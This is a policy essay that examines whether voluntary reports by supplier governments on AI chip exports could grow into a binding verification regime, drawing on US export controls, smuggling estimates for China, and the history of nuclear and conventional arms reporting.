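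By contrast, the rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters have to report sales to them.

The November rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent instead of buying. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers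 of eight chips each, would reach the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also set out checks for companies that fabricate or package chips. If the designer of an advanced chip lacks approved or authorised status, the rules presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip until the factory shows otherwise. The November rule left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

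Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how much the earlier rules missed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that companies shipped it billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it was based in Singapore. BIS therefore had no licence applications to examine. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's count at its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Investigators suspect that chips went to China, but nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so are.

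American rules still do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire names Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, as a possible source of Megaspeed's later supplies. A sale inside the country is not an export, so it would not appear in an export report either.

### What other governments and international bodies receive

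US export rules apply to many chips made in foreign factories and to later resales, so a Taiwanese server builder or a Malaysian reseller may need a US licence in addition to anything its own government requires. Enforcing these rules is difficult, and Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips owned by a foreign company unless the US and that company's government have agreed to cooperate.

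So far the United States has sought that cooperation country by country. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, according to an interview with the Malaysian trade minister reported by Fortune (2025). The minister, who had formed a task force to tighten the rules, said the United States wanted to make sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

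None of the four kinds of American report goes to an international body. The Commerce Department, which keeps the chip records, also handles the declarations of nuclear activities that companies make under the Additional Protocol, and those go on to the IAEA. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) summarises a notice requesting comments on the forms used for these declarations.

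### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. According to McGuire, the answers were evasive. The public estimates of smuggling therefore come from researchers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China, using two methods. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts for false or overstated allegations and scales up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, and allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

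The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated the 2024 trade, partly from reports about sellers. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. At face value, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, later extrapolated the CNAS estimate to 2025.

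| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

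The combined figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. It amounts to about 466,000 chips, close to the "over 450,000" that Tavenner (2026) cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

These estimates are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model borrows CNAS's method and some of its numbers. The diversion model is more independent, but almost nine-tenths of the allegations behind it come from two cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro. It also depends on a guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light.

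Customs records offer a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

This is transit matching with public statistics, except that here the trade appears in the importer's records but not the exporter's. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them from customs. The $3.2 billion gap does not prove smuggling, because some of the servers may contain no restricted chips and two customs services can assign the same cargo to different countries.

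C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the diversion of chips. China also gets AI computing power by renting chips remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A rented chip can stay in its declared data centre for years, so neither an export report nor a location check would show anything unusual.

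### American proposals to check where chips are

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, but a determined smuggler can fool them. Prosecutors allege that men linked to Super Micro sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

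Alternatively, a trusted server at a known place could send each chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could lengthen this time but not shorten it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cheap, though it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

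Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require such checks. The version the House Rules Committee (2025) published gave the Commerce Department a year to require a location-checking mechanism on covered chips before export, and put a notification duty on companies with export licences. A later text (House Rules Committee, 2026) begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them.

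The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with little open resistance on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while the vote tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records 42 to 0. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report on Senator Banks's website, said the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 5 December, McGuire still thought Congress would probably pass three export control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

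Like the existing reports, the location data would go to the American government.

### Proposals for an international register

Several papers propose a role for an international body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which chip owners and data centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are. Every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. If a company in Singapore removed 500 chips from its entry and no buyer added them, the regulator would see at once that the chips were unaccounted for. The Additional Protocol, by contrast, does not cover an item's later resale within the buyer's country.

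The same paper discusses shared export controls, under which exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority to sell chips to listed countries. It identifies a weakness in this approach, since a country could later break the agreement.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs the IAEA with an "International Artificial Intelligence Agency" and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its options for strengthening today's export controls include a unique number for each advanced chip, a registry to track the chips, and audits of each chip's chain of custody.

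A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require far more of states than reports. Each state would have to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident that a cluster was free of prohibited work, the operator would have to switch it off.

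Avellar and Grunewald argue that the United States could first test verification methods in its own export controls and later use the ones that work to monitor an international agreement. As an early step, BIS could build a platform that gives accredited private auditors secure access to the electronic export filings, which only American agencies can currently see.

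## Could voluntary supplier reports start an AI chip regime?

Suppose the governments that control the supply of AI chips began telling an international body what they export, as three governments did with nuclear material in 1974. The argument that this could grow into a binding regime has six premises:

1. A few supplier states see most transfers of AI chips and hold the records.
2. Those states would gain enough from sharing the records to do so.
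3. They can agree on a list of chips and keep it current.
4. A trusted body can receive the data and protect trade secrets.
5. That body can check the data against an independent record.
6. Voluntary reports tend to become binding.

If premises 1 to 5 hold, the reports would be useful even if they stayed voluntary. Premise 6 is necessary only for the further conclusion that they could start a regime.

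Conventional weapons are a second test of these premises, alongside nuclear exports. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which all UN members can voluntarily report their yearly exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon, from tanks to warships. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to submit similar reports.

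### Premise 1: a few supplier states see most transfers

The chip trade is even more concentrated than the arms trade. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) cites figures showing that five states accounted for 75% of the volume of major weapons exports from 2012 to 2021, and twenty states for 98%. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all leading AI chips, so Taiwan alone could count most of them as they are exported.

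But no single government has all the records. American licence applications name the buyer, but American export filings omit a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Taiwanese customs officers see that server leave but may not know who will use it. If a Malaysian reseller then passes it on, the American and Taiwanese governments may both be unaware of the transfer.

Nuclear export reports also covered only the first buyer. This mattered less than it would for AI chips, because a reactor vessel has few possible users and seldom changes hands, while an AI server will work in almost any data centre.

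Export reports also leave out chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei makes for Chinese customers. The Register has the same gap. It invites states to report weapons they buy from their own factories, but Holtom and colleagues found that only four did so in the 2022 round. Its founders had expected to extend it to domestic production and military holdings. Chalmers and Greene (1999) write in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* that two reviews ended without agreement on this, partly because China, India and Israel were not ready to accept it.

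The premise therefore holds for how many leading chips leave the factory and which country they go to first, but it is much weaker for where they end up.

### Premise 2: the suppliers would gain enough to share

The United States has the clearest reason to want better records, since it is trying to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers. But it would learn nothing new by giving its own records to an international body unless other governments shared theirs in return, such as Taiwanese and Mexican records of shipments that never pass through American territory. A few governments could exchange such records more directly among themselves than by reporting to a body open to all.

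Taiwan and Mexico have less to gain. They would have to collect the data, and their server builders might lose orders to competitors whose sales stayed private. But those builders sell largely to American customers, which gives the US government some influence.

Nuclear export reports also had a purpose that AI chip reports would lack. By 1974 many importing states had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the reports helped the IAEA check that promise. No country has made a comparable promise about AI chips, so a report that a country had bought 40,000 of them would not reveal a breach of anything, except perhaps American export law. China would have good reason to see the scheme as a way of enforcing that law.

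The Register shows that exporters will sometimes report without such a promise. It sets no limit on how many tanks a state may buy and is meant to warn of dangerous build-ups. Yet Holtom and colleagues found that all 20 of the largest arms exporters had reported at least once, and half of them in at least 27 of 30 years. They attribute this in many cases to national laws and regulations. Nuclear suppliers, too, mostly volunteered information that their licensing offices already held. By that reasoning, the United States is likely to volunteer reports, while a government with no chip controls of its own is unlikely to do so.

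### Premise 3: they can agree on a list and keep it current

Chips are easier to define than centrifuge parts. A nuclear licensing officer has to judge whether a company "especially designed or prepared" a pump for nuclear use. American rules already convert an AI chip's measurable speed into a score called total processing performance, so two officials with the same data sheet should get the same result.

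Any threshold gives designers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose exporters had to report every chip with a score of 5,000 or more. They would report one Nvidia H100, which scores about 15,800, but not four chips that score 4,900 each and 19,600 together. Governments could close this gap by adding up the scores in each order, but then they would also receive reports about large orders of gaming cards.

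In other regimes, keeping the list current has been the harder problem. As of 2023, the IAEA's Board had never amended Annex II of the Additional Protocol. The Register's seven categories have hardly changed, although a group of government experts meets every three years to review it. Its members were invited to report small arms from 2003, but the UN began to "request" these reports only in 2017, according to *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020).

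A formula would avoid much of this delay because it would cover a new chip the day it goes on sale. Governments would only have to agree on changes to the threshold, though they might eventually have to change the formula too, for example if new designs gained more from faster memory than from faster processing. Even so, this is one of the argument's stronger premises, because no formula could have picked out the centrifuge valves that Annex II leaves out.

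### Premise 4: a trusted body can receive the data

The IAEA has received nuclear export reports since 1974, and outsiders still know very little about what is in them. An international body can therefore keep commercial secrets for decades.

The Arms Trade Treaty has looser rules for protecting secrets. A government can leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of its report, or restrict the whole report to the treaty's secretariat and other members. The share of reports that governments kept from the public rose from 8% for 2015 to 30% for 2025 (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*). Of the 50 governments that published reports for 2024, 15 said they had withheld something (Stohl and Bramlett 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*). Belgium, for example, did not give the number of missiles it had sent to Ukraine.

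Chip companies would want to hide their customers and sales volumes from competitors. If access to the reports were restricted, this information would be protected and the reports could still be checked, which would be impossible if companies left figures out. A single body could receive the full data and publish only totals, provided that governments trusted its staff.

No such body exists for chips, and Taiwan's status makes one hard to create. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN has not asked it to report to the Register. China reported for the Register's first five years, then stopped in 1998 to protest a footnote in which the United States listed its arms exports to Taiwan. France avoided the dispute by omitting its sales to Taiwan, which Chalmers and Greene put at 62% of French arms exports in 1997. They advised the United States, if it had to choose, to keep China in the Register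 and publish its Taiwan figures elsewhere.

That compromise would not work for chips. A register without Taiwan would leave out nearly every leading AI chip.

China eventually returned and published a Register report for 2024. Suppliers could also use a body outside the UN that admits economies as well as states, as the World Trade Organization does with Taiwan. Or they could begin without China, but that would confirm its suspicion that the reports were aimed at it.

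### Premise 5: the body can check the data

A British report of uranium shipped to Sweden was valuable because Sweden was legally required to account for the same uranium. No country has to account to an international body for its AI chips. The nearest equivalent is the report that some foreign data centres send the American government twice a year, and it covers only sites that the government has approved in advance.

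Under the Register, exporters and importers both report voluntarily, and anyone can compare their entries. Chalmers and Greene found that only about 40% of entries matched in the late 1990s, and that the rate had not improved significantly since the Register began. For American exports, the rate was 24%. Many exports had no matching import entry because only five of the ten largest importers had reported. Where both sides reported, the differences seldom seemed meant to mislead. Officials made mistakes, interpreted the categories differently or disagreed about when a transfer had taken place.

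The comparison sometimes worked well. South Africa reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found its own error and sent the UN a correction.

A legal duty to report did not solve the problem. *The Failure of Conventional Arms Reporting Under the Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund, 2018) cites an analysis by the treaty's supporters of 1,923 transfers that members reported for 2016. Only 172 matched the other government's report even in part, and 31, or 1.6%, matched exactly. Bromund, a critic who wanted the United States to withdraw its signature, calls the other 98.4% "unreliable or unverifiable". "Unverifiable" is the fairer word, because an accurate report has no match if the other government does not report. Two reports also will not match if one government counts licences and the other counts deliveries. In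 the 2024 reports, Germany listed licences for small arms and Poland listed actual exports. Denmark and Norway sometimes named the buyers only as "multiple states".

Chips should be easier to match across reports than rifles, because a few manufacturers make a limited number of models. Interpreting the remaining discrepancies is harder.

### An invented quarter in numbers

Suppose Ruritania, the imaginary country from the nuclear examples, agrees to declare how many AI chips are in its data centres. It declares 120,000 on 1 January. Supplier states report that they shipped it 40,000 more by the end of March. On 31 March Ruritania declares 151,000.

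expected stock = opening stock + reported shipments = 120,000 + 40,000 = 160,000

gap = expected stock − declared stock = 160,000 − 151,000 = 9,000

The gap is more than a fifth of the quarter's shipments. It could arise without any wrongdoing, or it could hide 3,000 smuggled chips:

| Where the 9,000 chips are | Innocent version | Guilty version | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea or in customs on 31 March | 3,500 | 3,500 | Shipping papers; the next declaration |
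| In a warehouse, waiting for power or cooling | 3,000 | 1,000 | A visit to the warehouse |
| Legally resold to another country | 1,200 | 1,200 | That country's own declaration |
| Faulty, and scrapped or returned | 800 | 300 | The manufacturer's returns records |
| Installed, but missed because two chips share one module | 500 | 0 | Model and serial numbers |
| Smuggled abroad | 0 | 3,000 | Evidence from outside the scheme |
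| Total | 9,000 | 9,000 | |

In the guilty version, Ruritania can give the same explanation as in the innocent one. It says 3,000 chips are in storage when only 1,000 are, and it overstates faults and counting errors by 500 chips each. The 3,000 missing chips would fill 375 servers. If they were H100s, their computing power would be almost four times the threshold at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for a data centre that rents to Chinese companies.

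The body receiving the reports could ask for documents, but it would need inspectors to check the warehouse, and a voluntary scheme would give it no right to send them.

Later reports would help, because smuggled chips would accumulate in the gap between exports and chips in use, while delayed chips would eventually leave it. A chip that was at sea in March should be running by June. If smuggling continued at the same rate for a year, smugglers would have taken 12,000 chips, but only about 4,500 would be in transit or storage at any one time. To explain the missing chips, Ruritania would have to claim that it was storing more chips every quarter or that its chips were failing at an implausible rate.

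All this assumes that the government declares its stock honestly. A government that knew about the smuggling could declare 154,000 chips instead of 151,000. The gap would then shrink to 6,000, all of which it could explain truthfully. Sweden could not safely have overstated its uranium stock, because IAEA inspectors could count the cylinders and measure their contents.

Ruritania could also declare nothing. The body would then know that 40,000 chips had left for Ruritania, but it would have no inconsistency to ask about. If Ruritania declared 165,000, the extra 5,000 would suggest that some exporter or reseller had not reported.

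### What could replace the missing accounts

Supplier states could create the receiving accounts themselves by making each export licence require the buyer to count its chips and report the total. The United States already does this for approved data centres. The buyer's duty would then come from the licence instead of a treaty. If the figures no longer matched, the supplier could refuse the next order, which the IAEA has never had the power to do.

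A buyer can still falsify a report it makes under a licence. Timed signals that show where a chip is running would let the supplier check the buyer's report, though not for chips in storage. Nvidia made a similar check when it did its own count at the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The count revealed a gap of about 50,000 processors but did not show where they had gone.

Other records would provide a check on the suppliers' reports. Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory closely follow the production of AI chips, so if Taiwan reported too few exports, South Korean memory sales could reveal the shortfall. This check would not show what buyers did with the chips.

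Reports that match nothing can still become useful when other evidence turns up. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had told the Register about its deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya. Ukraine's report named only Kenya, so journalists and arms specialists had to establish for themselves that at least some of the weapons for Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues write that because the report was public, it also allowed a public debate about Kenya's part in the trade.

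Premise 5 is false today for most of the chip trade. It could become true for buyers who need a licence and accept reporting as a condition, but that group would exclude many of the resellers and shell companies that smugglers use.

### Premise 6: voluntary reports tend to become binding

In the nuclear field, a legal duty to report has twice followed voluntary reporting. The UN Register of Conventional Arms and the Arms Trade Treaty look like a third case, though the link between them is looser.

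The idea of an arms register dates back at least to the end of the First World War, and several attempts to create one in the 1960s and 1970s failed. According to Chalmers and Greene, in *Developing the UN Register*, it became possible only after the Cold War ended and the Gulf War showed the consequences of uncontrolled arms sales. The Gulf War also exposed Iraq's nuclear purchases and put export reporting on the IAEA's agenda.

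Participation in the Register rose through the 1990s, fell for more than a decade and then partly recovered. The counts in the table come from Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar and from Nijs, except the 2012 figure, which comes from Global Issues' *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014).

| Year | States reporting to the Register | States reporting under the treaty, out of those obliged to |
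|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 83–98 a year | – |
| 2001 | 124 | – |
| 2012 | 72 | – |
| 2017 | 60 | 67 of 89 (75%) |
| 2021 | 65 | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| 2024 | 76 | 78 of 113 (69%) |
| 2025 | 72 | 70 of 115 (61%) |

Much of the Register's decline came from states with no trade in major weapons to declare. "Nil" returns made up 59% of reports in 2000–2003 but 10% for 2020. States with nothing to export also had little reason to join the nuclear schemes. From the mid-2010s, reports from some important traders, including the United States and France, were missing from the UN's website for certain years. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could not establish whether those governments had not reported or the UN had not posted their reports.

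The Register clearly influenced the treaty's text. The treaty covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms, and a government may submit the same information under both. Annex II of the Additional Protocol likewise reused the list from the voluntary nuclear scheme.

It is much less clear that the Register caused the treaty. Governments adopted the treaty in 2013, when participation in the Register had been falling for years. The treaty's main purpose is to regulate arms transfers, and reporting is only one part of it. Bromund attributes the treaty to a campaign by non-governmental organisations that were frustrated with the existing institutions. If that is right, the Register contributed to the treaty partly because people were dissatisfied with it.

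The legal duty did bring in more reports. For 2015, the treaty's first reporting year, 58 of its members reported on small arms, while only 23 states gave the Register such information, according to *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026). The treaty has also helped to revive the Register. Since 2021, governments have been able to tick a box on their treaty reports to let the UN use the reports for the Register as well, and they gave that permission for 41 of the 70 reports for 2025.

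Compliance with the treaty looks worse in the table than it is. Governments often report late, so there has been more time for reports on older years to arrive. When Nijs counts only the reports that had arrived by the first members' conference after each deadline, the rate falls from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017, and has since stayed between 54% and 64%. Many of the newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers. Among the 61 states that owed a report for 2015, 83% had reported for 2024 by March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). But Stohl and Bramlett found that 23 members had never sent a required report as of October 2025, and 17 of those were small island states or among the world's poorest countries.

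A binding treaty can also fail to include an important supplier that took part in a voluntary scheme. The United States, the largest arms exporter, reported to the Register for years but never became a party to the treaty. An AI chip treaty without the United States would achieve very little.

In the Americas, voluntary reporting also came before a binding duty, but reporting under both arrangements later stopped. From 1996 the Organization of American States asked its members to share their Register reports, and in 1999 it adopted a convention that made reports on arms purchases compulsory. Eight states shared their Register reports for 2010, and none did for any year after 2012. Seventeen states had ratified the convention by 2020, but only eight had ever reported under it, and Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found no reports on transfers after 2014. In West Africa, 14 of 15 states ratified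 a convention that required reports on small arms purchases, but by 2020 the regional organisation had not set up a public reporting system.

The claim that voluntary reports "tend to become binding" is therefore too strong. Voluntary reporting leaves behind a list, a form and officials who know how to fill it in, which are useful if governments later decide to write a treaty. But governments have made that decision for other reasons, and sometimes slowly. The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol four years after the voluntary scheme, while the Arms Trade Treaty took effect 23 years after the General Assembly created the Register. Computing power is growing so fast that a chip regime that took 23 years would arrive far too late to govern today's build-up.

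### If the Additional Protocol had never followed

We can also judge how much the binding step matters by asking what the IAEA would know today if the Board had stopped at the 1993 voluntary scheme.

Without the Additional Protocol, the Agency would know much the same about nuclear material, because the duty to report it comes mainly from older agreements. It would know less about equipment, but perhaps not drastically less. Few members of the voluntary scheme were reporting in 2022, but Goodman and Stern attribute this to the protocol. The main suppliers might well have kept reporting if the protocol had not existed, as the largest arms exporters did to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

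A voluntary list of equipment might even be more up to date than a binding one. The Board amended the voluntary nuclear list twice in its first few years, each time less than a year after the suppliers changed theirs. The Board could have added centrifuge valves in 2007 without imposing a duty on anyone.

The Agency would have lost far more of its ability to follow up. Importing states would not have had to confirm a purchase when asked, describe their centrifuge factories or let inspectors visit the place where an item had gone. The Agency could still have asked questions, but states could have ignored them. Iran would not have applied the protocol between 2016 and 2021, and the Agency could not have concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

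If this is right, willing suppliers could provide much of the export data on AI chips without a treaty. They would need binding rules mainly for the importing side, where premise 5 is weakest.

### Three possible first steps

Governments could send parallel letters, as in 1974, or join a scheme with a shared list, as in 1993. Companies could also report first, an approach that had no real counterpart in the nuclear case.

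| First step | What it would need | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel letters | Two or three willing governments, matching terms, someone to receive the data, and legal authority to share what companies supplied in confidence | Exports by destination, from each government's existing records | Without common definitions, the figures may not add up |
| Shared scheme | A formula and threshold, a standard form, deadlines, a small staff, confidentiality rules and a way to make changes | Comparable figures from all participants | Slow to negotiate, and participation may fade |
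| Reports by firms | Contracts or licence conditions, an independent auditor, and protection from competitors | Production, sales and returns, possibly down to serial numbers | Companies profit from the sales they would be reporting |

The quickest way to start would be for supplier governments to commit to reporting by letter, as nuclear suppliers did in 1974. The United States could send a letter on its own authority, and Mexico or South Korea could copy its terms. If no international body would accept a letter from Taiwan, Taiwan could send its data directly to the other governments. To avoid counting the same chip twice, the governments would have to specify in their letters which of them reports a server that goes from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly and then to Texas.

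A shared scheme would settle such questions for everyone, but the nuclear version took more than a year to negotiate and lost most of its content during the talks. Based on the weapons record, designers of a chip scheme should ask for a nil return, so that silence is not mistaken for having nothing to report. They should also let one form serve both the national licensing office and the international body, since a similar shortcut helped revive the Register.

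Company reports would contain the most detail. Reports from one fabricator, three memory makers and three server builders could cover most of the supply, and a Taiwanese company could send figures to an auditor despite Taiwan's diplomatic status. Companies also keep records after the sale, because customers ask for repairs and replacements. But a company has little reason to look hard for smuggling by a good customer, and it could stop reporting when the figures became embarrassing. Governments could prevent that by making the reports a condition of an export licence. Reporting would then be compulsory for the company, but the government could still decide what to share abroad.

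Governments could combine the three steps and test them in one importing country before negotiating anything larger. Malaysia would be an obvious candidate, since the United States asked it in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. Server builders would report what they sent, Malaysian data centres would report what they held, and an auditor would visit a sample of warehouses. After four quarters, the governments would know how large the gap between reported shipments and holdings normally was, and whether it was growing.
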